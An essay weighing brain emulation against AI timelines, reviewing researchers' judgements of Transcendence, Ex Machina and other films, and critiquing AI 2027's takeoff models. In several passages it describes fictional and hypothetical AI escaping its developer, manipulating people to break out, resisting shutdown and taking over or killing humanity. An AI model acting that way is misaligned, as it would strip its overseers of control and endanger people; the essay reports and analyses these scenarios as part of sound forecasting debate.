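Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated people, whom he calls ems, and assumes they arrive before any other human-level AI. He compared emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers can write an emulator for the old machine without understanding the program, whereas writing an equally good program from scratch might take far longer.

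Hanson also thought AI was progressing slowly. When he met experienced AI researchers, he asked how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about one.

This second reason has held up poorly. In using his informal poll, Hanson assumed that progress would continue at the old pace, but AI sped up, and researchers' combined forecast for human-level AI is now 2042. His comparison with moving a program still holds, but emulation has turned out to need a great deal of knowledge about neurons, which nobody has yet assembled even for a worm.

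Hanson also makes an argument that does not depend on AI being slow. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he calls it "pretty crazy" to expect a single team to invent artificial general intelligence in one leap, because computer science has advanced in many modest steps. If AI takes over jobs gradually, some should be left for ems whenever they arrive. He adds that his scenario would still be relevant if ems at first earned only 10 percent of the world's income.

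So far AI has improved in many steps, at several competing companies, but gradual progress can still be fast. If the first emulation ran in 2073, AI would have to leave a substantial share of valuable work undone for almost another half-century. The emulation would also have to compete on price. Even to do accounting, it would need the computing power for an entire brain, which an AI system built for accounting doesn't need.

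On the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), 434 forecasters collectively gave Hanson's order of events a 1 percent chance. The question's terms, as given in an earlier copy headed *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, require a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human, and there is no winner if neither emulation nor human-level AI arrives by 2060. We can therefore learn little from the 1 percent about a world where AI stalls. The only forecast for that case comes from another small play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, where the price implied a 38 percent chance. One commenter there, who has published papers on emulation, said they had become much more pessimistic about it happening before AGI.

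### How each could help the other

Even research aimed at emulation might produce AI first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems would make AI more capable without yielding an emulation. If neuroscientists discovered the exact rule by which neurons strengthen their connections, an AI company could start testing it in its own networks that week, but emulating a person would still require scanning and tracing that person's whole brain.

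Müller and Bostrom's respondents seem to have had a similar view, since 42 percent chose "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" and 29 percent chose emulation. But detailed brain maps have contributed little to AI so far. The worm's wiring diagram is decades old, and today's language models don't obviously draw on it. The argument is a good reason to expect AI before emulation, but a weaker reason to avoid emulation research, because AI companies are making rapid progress without such research.

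AI might also develop uploading. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected AI to speed up emulation, and software that traces neurons has already done so. A superintelligent AI could presumably design better microscopes and work out which biological details matter, but it would still need measurements from living brains, and those take time to collect.

Metaculus forecasters doubt that human mind uploading would quickly follow AGI. In October 2026, they gave a 4.5 percent chance that it would have happened five years after AGI, up from 1 percent a year earlier. Both forecasts come from *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, a question the user will_aldred wrote in 2024. Fewer than 90 people had answered it by either date, so a few new forecasters could account for much of the rise.

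The site's other forecasts are hard to combine with this one. In October 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding the two gives a date for superintelligence at the start of 2030, ten months before the median date for the first fully general AI, which makes little sense. Different people answer each question, and some never return to update their forecasts. But if the forecasters expect superintelligence in the 2030s at the latest and the first emulation in the 2070s, they seem to doubt that superintelligence would make uploading easy, or perhaps that anyone would make it a priority.

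Some people hope emulation will come before AI because they want emulations to make AI safer. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes two versions of this hope. Emulations might lead to powerful AI with more human values, or multiply the work of trusted people during a critical period. Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, took up the subject mainly for such reasons, but he writes that he is now less certain of them because AI is developing so fast.

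### How an upload could start a takeoff

If an emulation did come first, its owner could speed up research by copying it, running it faster or editing it to make it more intelligent.

Copying requires the least new knowledge. Training a human researcher takes decades, but a copy of an emulated researcher would start with all the original's skills. The number of copies the owner could afford depends on which of the necessary technologies arrived last. Sandberg measures this by how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one appears. If hardware arrived last, the number would be between 0.001 and 1, so a single emulation would cost between $1 million and $1 billion. If the price then halved every two years, it would take about 20 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, which would give society plenty of warning.

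If neuroscience were instead the last obstacle, cheap chips might already be plentiful when it was overcome. At 1,000 emulations per $1 million, a company with $1 billion could run a million emulations almost immediately. Some runs of Sandberg's model produce billions of emulations per $1 million, though he is unsure how plausible these results are. Metaculus forecasters expect emulation to be more expensive at first. In June 2026, their median forecast on *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was about $5,300 per hour the emulation experienced. At that rate, an emulated researcher working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $10.6 million a year, and a thousand would cost more than $10 billion.

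Copies would also think alike. Sandberg notes that if scanning was the last obstacle, a great many emulations might be copied from a few brains. A thousand copies of one physicist would probably have many of the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, so they would achieve less than a thousand different physicists would. In the growth models, this duplication lowers λ and makes an explosion less likely.

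Chips that can run 1,000 emulations at normal speed might instead run one at 1,000 times normal speed, if they can exchange signals quickly enough. That emulation would experience a year in less than nine hours. It could read, reason and write code at that pace, but a cell culture or a training run would take as long as before, which would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

Copying an emulation or running it faster doesn't make it more intelligent, but could still start a feedback loop if the emulated researchers found ways to run emulations on fewer chips. Suppose the first emulation tracked the small molecules in each neuron as a precaution, and researchers then found that tracking them was unnecessary. By the 2008 roadmap's estimates, the same chips could then run up to ten million times as many emulated people. Researchers could make that discovery only once, and later savings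 would probably be smaller.

Having a brain, whether living or emulated, is not enough to know how to improve it. Sandberg (2013) says in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* that the advantage of emulation is copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". For the same reason, the finished emulation would come with no explanation of how it works. Its owner would have the state of every neuron but not know which ones to change to produce a better mathematician. This weakens the assumption in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that an emulation could raise its own intelligence by modifying itself.

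The owner could still proceed by trial and error, changing something in one copy, testing it against an unchanged copy and keeping whichever did better. This would be far quicker than experimenting on living people and safer for the original, but it would raise ethical problems if the copies were conscious. Small changes, such as adjusting the chemicals that affect attention, might bring some improvement. Larger ones would be more likely to do damage, because the brain did not evolve as a set of separate parts that an engineer can replace.

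AI developers do not fully understand their systems either, yet they improve them every few months through training, which automatically adjusts billions of connections in whatever direction raises a score. Nobody has a comparable method for making a simulated human brain more intelligent while keeping the person's memories and character intact.

However, emulated researchers might not need to edit themselves to start a takeoff. A million copies of a good AI researcher could work on ordinary AI, using methods that already work, and the AI they built would then cause the takeoff. This would require human AI researchers to still be worth copying when emulation becomes possible. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 0.5 percent.

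## Researchers' judgements of films about uploading and takeoff

In the 2014 film *Transcendence*, directed by Wally Pfister, an uploaded human mind starts a takeoff. Terrorists shoot the AI researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet, which leaves him only weeks to live. His wife Evelyn decides to upload him because a colleague, since murdered, had recently uploaded a monkey. She steals advanced processors and does it with one friend in an abandoned warehouse. As soon as the copy wakes up, it starts rewriting its own code. It escapes to the internet and makes a fortune on the stock market. Two years later it controls swarms of tiny machines that heal the sick, clean up rivers and can take control of people. A computer virus then destroys it, along with the internet.

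Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed the film on the radio in May 2014, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies*. They found the upload absurd but took the idea of runaway intelligence seriously. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the AI researcher Stephen Miller also wrote reviews.

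### The scan

Russell called the upload "the most difficult part to swallow", according to The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines*. The film's scientists attach perhaps 25 electrodes to Will's scalp and drill a little way into his brain. Electrodes detect electrical activity, but a brain also has an intricate structure of billions of neurons and trillions of connections.

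By a rough calculation, the electrodes would collect less than half of 1 percent of the data needed for a copy. Koch put the number of connections, or synapses, at about a quadrillion, so a copy would need at least a petabyte, even at one byte per synapse. If 25 electrodes each took 30,000 two-byte readings a second continuously for four weeks, they would collect about 3.6 terabytes. Most of these data would also describe the combined activity of many cells, not the state of any one synapse.

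Koch said that uploading a brain was not even remotely possible. He said scientists did not know how much detail a copy would need, and that if it needed every molecule in every synapse, they were "almost infinitely far removed" from making one. He added that they could not yet accurately simulate even a worm with 302 nerve cells.

The film's scientific advisers, José Carmena and Michel Maharbiz, did not defend the upload either. Both worked at Berkeley, where their research included links between brains and machines. In NBC News' *Depp Impact*, Carmena said that what the film shows would not happen within 30 years, because "we don't even understand what consciousness is". This is a weak reason, since an engineer might copy a brain accurately without understanding why it is conscious, just as someone can copy a book in a language they cannot read. Maharbiz made the more practical objection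 that uploading would require new technology for connecting to the brain. He thought trying to build that technology could be useful even if nobody ever uploaded a mind.

The futurist Giulio Prisco liked the film *Transcendence* and thinks uploading is possible in principle. But in *"Transcendence" A Movie Review*, Prisco (2014) complained that the story seems to take place in the present, which could make viewers think uploading might arrive next week. He thought uploading even a monkey was still decades away.

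These people objected to the film's date and method for uploading, but none of them said uploading could never happen. Koch's most pessimistic remark applied only if a copy had to include every molecule.

### Memories and consciousness

The copy in the film remembers Will's life and still loves Evelyn, although the friend who helped make it comes to doubt that it is really Will. Koch said the memory of a first kiss is stored in the synapses. If so, the film's method could not have preserved Will's memories, because electrodes on the scalp cannot measure individual synapses. Most of the neuroscientists Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed ten years later shared Koch's view of where memories are stored.

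When another scientist asks the copy to prove that it is self-aware, it asks whether he can prove that he is. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, calls this a running joke about a serious question, since nobody knows whether an AI can be sentient. Koch told Science Friday that programmers would surely be able to make machines that act as if they have feelings and say that they do. Without an agreed theory of consciousness, though, nobody could tell whether the machines were right. The World introduces this remark by saying Koch thought we might well be able to program a computer to be conscious, a stronger claim than he makes in the quote. Koch later argued that an ordinary computer could not be conscious even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

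Russell said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back, because nobody had any idea how to do it.

### Self-improvement

Russell found what happens after the upload much more plausible. Once a machine is intelligent enough to improve its own software and hardware, he said, "there's no limit to how smart it can become". It could add any amount of hardware and rewrite itself with better algorithms. MIRI's *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence* gives a longer extract from the interview, in which Russell applies this to Will, who becomes far more intelligent than any human because his brain runs on enormous computing power.

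This argument works better for ordinary AI than for an upload, because Will would not automatically know how to improve his own brain. In the film he starts improving billions of simulated neurons as soon as he wakes up, which no neuroscientist would know how to do.

"No limit" is also too strong, even for ordinary AI, because an intelligence explosion could level off. Koch made the more careful claim that no law of nature limits intelligence to the human level, which leaves room for a higher limit.

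Baum thought the film, if anything, understated what AI might do. He described the uploaded Will as "a fairly soft takeoff" and as less powerful than the AI that many commentators believed people could build. The upload relies on Evelyn's help, and after two years its opponents can still reach its compound and argue with it. Baum seems to have been using the older terms, since most people who discuss takeoff now would call two years rapid.

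Miller, the most dismissive of the reviewers, wrote of *Transcendence* that realism was "hilariously tossed out" as soon as any of the scientists spoke. He didn't say which lines he meant, so his review is evidence that the dialogue annoyed an AI researcher, but not of his views on self-improvement. He also said that AI was at best decades away from being "ethically interesting", a view that Russell, Koch and Baum plainly did not share.

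### Nanotechnology

The reviewers said less about the film's nanotechnology. Baum accepted it as part of the story and asked whether Will used it well. Prisco called it overstated. He also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who spoke at the film's launch in Beijing and thought the part set two years after the upload was "a bit 1950s SF potboiler style".

This part seems less plausible than the self-improvement because Will could rewrite software in seconds, but he would have to build and test physical machines. If each round of tests took a month, he would have time for about 24 rounds before the second half of the film. In those rounds he would have to invent machines that copy themselves and work in soil, water and living bodies. Simulations might replace some tests, but probably not all.

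Koch mentioned a meeting where physicists voted on the greatest threats to human existence. To his surprise, nuclear war came first, followed by runaway AI and "grey goo" (tiny machines that multiply out of control). The vote shows that some scientists took such machines seriously as a danger, but it does not suggest that anyone thought they could be developed in two years.

### The danger behind the plot

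Russell compared a superintelligent machine to a genie that grants exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. A machine told to end human suffering might end human life as the surest way to do so. He thought closing every such loophole would be extremely hard, and pointed out that legislators had been trying for 300 years to write tax laws without loopholes.

This argument requires neither an upload nor a conscious machine. FHI, an Oxford institute that studied risks to humanity's future, quotes Russell's contribution to the website Edge, in which he said his main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make very good decisions in pursuit of goals that people had specified badly. Russell (2019) criticised Hollywood's favourite plot, in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people, for the same reason.

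*Transcendence* is closer to Russell's worry than most films about AI, because Will seems to want to help. He cures people and restores forests, and his opponents come to fear how he does it and what he may do next.

Baum was more concerned that nobody might be able to undo a mistake. The characters can destroy Will only because Evelyn persuades him to accept the virus, and a real AI might never give anyone that opportunity. Baum also thought the characters might have been wrong to destroy him. If doing so ended the internet and other electronics for good, humanity could never settle in space, where it could survive far longer than the billion years or so it could have on Earth. If the loss was temporary, destroying Will was right, because it gave people time to plan a safer AI.

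That conclusion depends on Baum's judgement, based on Will's record in the film, that Will would probably have gone on improving the world. Russell's genie is a reason to doubt that judgement, because a machine with badly specified goals might do nothing but good for two years, until it became powerful enough to achieve those goals in a way nobody intended.

### The Hawking article

While *Transcendence* was still in cinemas, The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned readers not to conclude from films like this one that highly intelligent machines were only science fiction.

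The article makes modest claims about likelihood. It says that recent successes, such as self-driving cars and Siri, would "probably pale" beside what the coming decades would bring. It says only that an "explosive transition" to superhuman intelligence is possible and that events might differ from those in the film. It gives no probability or date for the transition and does not discuss whether anyone could upload a brain.

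The first part of the argument is that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. This is a good reason to think that superhuman intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how quickly it would arrive. The second part, about speed, relies on Good's argument that intelligent machines could repeatedly improve their own design, without discussing whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

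Hawking's fame brought the article a lot of attention, but only Russell, who wrote it with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek, was an AI researcher. Tegmark had just helped to found the Future of Life Institute, one of four organisations that the article names as doing serious research on the subject.

Some of the coverage changed the message. The authors had written that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines could be the worst mistake in history. io9 ran the headline *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, which makes AI itself the potential mistake.

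CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports Russell's view, later that year, that he did not have to show that a disaster was likely, because a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to study a danger that could end human history, but it means that his 2014 warnings don't count as forecasts that a rapid takeoff would probably happen.

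### *Her* and *Ex Machina*

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) also depicts a kind of takeoff, in which AI assistants outgrow their users and eventually leave. Miller preferred it to *Transcendence* because its invented world was consistent and led to interesting conclusions. He was praising the storytelling, and said he did not always expect realism from a film. Prisco liked the slightly futuristic clothes and gadgets in *Her*, which make it clear that the technology does not exist yet.

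Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2015) had closer ties to research. Garland drew on a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, while writing the script, and Shanahan then became one of the film's scientific advisers, according to Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). In the film, a programmer has to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious, although he can see that she is a machine. Koch discussed the same question in CUNY TV's *"Ex_Machina" & "Blade Runner"* (2015), along with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation.

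*Ex Machina* has little bearing on uploading or takeoff. Ava is not a copy of anyone, and the film ends before she could start improving herself. She escapes by manipulating the programmer, and Russell's reasoning implies that this manipulation would be just as dangerous if she felt nothing.

### The 2014 judgements in 2026

Koch's doubts about uploading have held up well. Nobody has emulated the worm, and researchers still don't know how much detail a human emulation would need. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain, and researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years for a mouse's. But Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fly, so the worm has turned out to be a poor guide to what is possible in larger brains.

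Carmena's 30 years will not be up until 2044. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey expected a human emulation much later than that.

Miller's view of AI has held up worst. Twelve years after the film, employees of American AI companies were asking their government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. His remark was doubtful even in 2014, when campaigners were already calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The remark is easier to defend if he meant that AI was decades away from having feelings that anyone should care about.

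The Hawking article was right that Siri would soon look unimpressive. Its complaint that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks is out of date, because AI companies and governments now employ people to do it. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell said that many of his colleagues associated the subject with science fiction or took warnings as an attack on their field, and that a panel of the main American AI society had concluded that the technology was too distant to worry about. A few months later, he told Science Friday that senior researchers were becoming concerned in private. By 2026, some of the best-known people in the field were voicing such concerns in public.

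It is not yet clear whether Russell was right about self-improvement. AI has begun to speed up AI research, but that process still involves thousands of people and a growing supply of chips, whereas Will needs only himself and a few stolen processors to begin. The film's order of events looks less likely than it did in 2014, since this speed-up did not require an uploaded brain.

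## Researchers' judgements of written takeoff scenarios

The best-known rapid takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of its authors. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. The authors gave a date for each step and published the calculations behind the dates, so critics could check both the story and the calculations.

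In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents to speed up its own research. The agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then cause an intelligence explosion in 2027. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* summarises the worse of the two endings, in which the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival. Uploading comes after superintelligence in this story, the reverse of the order in *Transcendence*.

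### How the authors chose the dates

The takeoff begins in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) timed each later step by first estimating how long human researchers would need to complete it without help from AI or a bigger supply of chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software progress at the start and end of the step, and simulated a gradual rise from one speed to the other.

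| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Speed of software progress | Human research needed for the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | (assumed) | 5 times normal | 4 years |
| AI equal to the best human AI researcher, but faster | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| AI far better than any human AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
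| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

Four years of research would take almost ten months at five times the normal speed, or two months at 25 times. The simulation, in which the speed rises from five to 25 times normal, gave a median of about four months. That median allows for a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best researchers.

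Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster but speed up research only fivefold, since experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. They listed ways plentiful coding would still help, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts. They then guessed a factor for each and multiplied them.

The same method gave 417 for the next milestone, but the authors thought this was too high, so they used small surveys instead and settled on 25. In one survey, eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors, estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better judgement about experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, and the authors set the third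 milestone two such jumps above the best human. Two jumps multiply the speed by 3.25 squared, or about 10, which raises it from 25 to 250.

AI 2027 derives the 19 years from two other guesses. It assumes that building AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher would take ten years of human research, and that matching its best researcher would take five more. That second step increases total research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to almost 34. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19.

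Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that they were very uncertain, though a story can show only one date from a range. Their 80 percent range for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Bottlenecks

The authors' median guesses imply research returns of about 4, twice the top of Eth and Davidson's best-guess range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Davidson mainly measures how efficiently new software can match old results, and so misses abilities the old software could never reach. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think that efficiency understates progress, but it does not show that returns are as high as 4.

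According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Epoch's Erdil and Barnett put returns near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data. Erdil and Barnett also thought AI might automate AI research after most other work, because the research requires such broad abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first and plenty of data to do it with. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures from 2026 support them on this point, but do not establish how high the returns are.

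Kokotajlo and Lifland also answer the objection from Amdahl's law, which is that if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can go at most twice as fast. They reply that research could go faster than that if AI chose much better experiments, and they are right that the law assumes the work itself stays the same. Their answer then depends on how much better than people AI could become at choosing experiments. They think the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better, because they see no sign that human researchers are close to a limit. This is a guess, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still lacked this skill.

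### The curve that reaches infinity

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains why a superhuman coder might arrive as early as 2027. It extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and gives a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling of that length takes 10 percent less time than the last, even before AI begins speeding up research.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon does not affect that date. When a Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave 2035 as its median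 date for a superhuman coder.

The result depends heavily on the 10 percent, but the original model included no uncertainty about it. titotal also showed that two curves fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, though one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The model then added the effect of AI on research speed. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. A graph that the authors had shared as their prediction also did not come from the model.

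Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and withdrew one of their arguments for the curve. They kept the curve because they thought the step from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be easier than the step from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also said nobody could forecast this from data alone. Lifland's updated models allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent and moved his median dates from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The authors later found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way, which had made the median about nine months too early.

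Other readers disagreed about how much the criticism mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes its substance but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the objections to the curve but defends using imperfect models.

The critique is convincing about the curve, which had little support from data or theory. However, it covers only the time before the superhuman coder arrives. titotal is also confident that a software intelligence explosion would not work, but does not argue for this in the critique.

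### The revised forecast

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model gave a median of about 2032 for the superhuman coder, five years later than the earliest version of the old forecast. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that point, partly because the old model had wrongly left out diminishing returns to software research. Another year came from counting computing power for experiments as an input. With these changes, the group accepted part of the argument about bottlenecks.

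They also expected a slower takeoff. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed took about 70 percent as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if AI improved only at choosing and interpreting experiments. The loop would then need more chips or better coding to keep accelerating. Doublings still got shorter in 38 percent of the simulations.

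Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three. He therefore still considered a rapid takeoff more likely than not, but not one as fast as in the story. Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when takeoff would start, and he expected little evidence about speed in the following year.

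### Comparing the story with events

In February 2026, the group estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The group raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July and gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August.

The results varied between measures. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, well below the predicted 85. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the old model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. The authors also thought the story exaggerated the leading company's advantage, which they put at no more than two months rather than the story's three to nine.

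Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The AI Futures Project gave each category equal weight so that computing power would not dominate the overall average. Giving each prediction equal weight would have raised that average to 75 percent.

The prediction most relevant to takeoff was that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February, the authors judged that this speedup was behind schedule, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that by October AI had made the company's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because model scores also reflect growth in computing power. Even so, the prediction now looks more accurate than it did in February.

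At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Without that adjustment, at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would start between March and October 2027 and end between March 2028 and early 2029.

However, this arithmetic stretches the whole scenario by the same factor, although the speed of its early and later parts depends on different things. People still did most of the research in the period the authors graded. The speed of the later part depends on the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 and on estimates of how much research each step requires, none of which anyone has tested. 2025 and 2026 could have looked much the same even if returns to research were too low to sustain an explosion.

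The grade is therefore better evidence about when a takeoff might start than about how fast it would be. It does not settle every dispute about the start date, either. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree about timelines largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal, so both could accept the same grade and keep their forecasts. A more direct test of speed would come once AI could do all the coding at a leading company. If it still fell far short of the best researchers two years later, the four or five months the story allows for that step would have been much too short.

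### Two other scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, made a simpler case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagined 100 million automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected this acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner considered limited computing power the most important bottleneck. He assumed that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, so each doubling of effort would increase the pace by just 12 percent. That assumption is cautious about the initial jump, but his case for continued acceleration still depends on returns to research, which he judged from the same uncertain evidence as everyone else.

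He credited his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the best objection he had heard. If extra researchers would speed up AI so much, why don't the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories? One answer is that academics cannot see the laboratories' unpublished work. Another is that they have too few chips, which would also be a problem for a huge automated workforce sharing a fixed supply.

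Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also tell a takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from its developer and gains power before it becomes superintelligent, so the plot depends less on a very fast takeoff. They are much more confident about how such a story would end than about how it would unfold.

### Why detail is persuasive

A detailed scenario comes true only if every event in it happens, while its outcome alone could come about in many other ways. The scenario therefore cannot be more likely than its least likely event, and adding details cannot make it more likely. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely because the details help them picture how one event leads to the next, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

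Lifland's updated models gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The original takeoff forecast gave roughly even odds that superintelligence would follow within about a year. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 12 to 20 percent. The whole story must be much less likely than 12 percent, because it also specifies what governments and rival companies do and has AI complete 95 years' worth of human research in about a month.

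The chance of a rapid takeoff is the combined chance of all the ways it could happen, including many that nobody has written down. *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in detail, but so is any month-by-month story of slow progress, so this is not a good reason to dismiss rapid takeoff.

The authors never claimed that events would follow their scenario. Their announcement said they hoped it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare, and on the scenario's website they compared it to military exercises about a war over Taiwan. They also argue that a concrete story lets forecasters check whether events are on track and adjust their expectations. A date alone can't be checked until it arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly criticizes Anthropic for not also predicting intermediate steps, and gives the company's forecast about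 a 6 percent chance of coming true.

titotal does not object to speculative stories or simple models, but to presenting the two together as rigorous research when people are basing life decisions on them. titotal recommends plans that would work across a wide range of possible futures. The group's own proposal of July 2026, an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, does not require the dates in *AI 2027* to be right. But the case for accepting the costs of such a delay is stronger if a rapid takeoff is a serious possibility.
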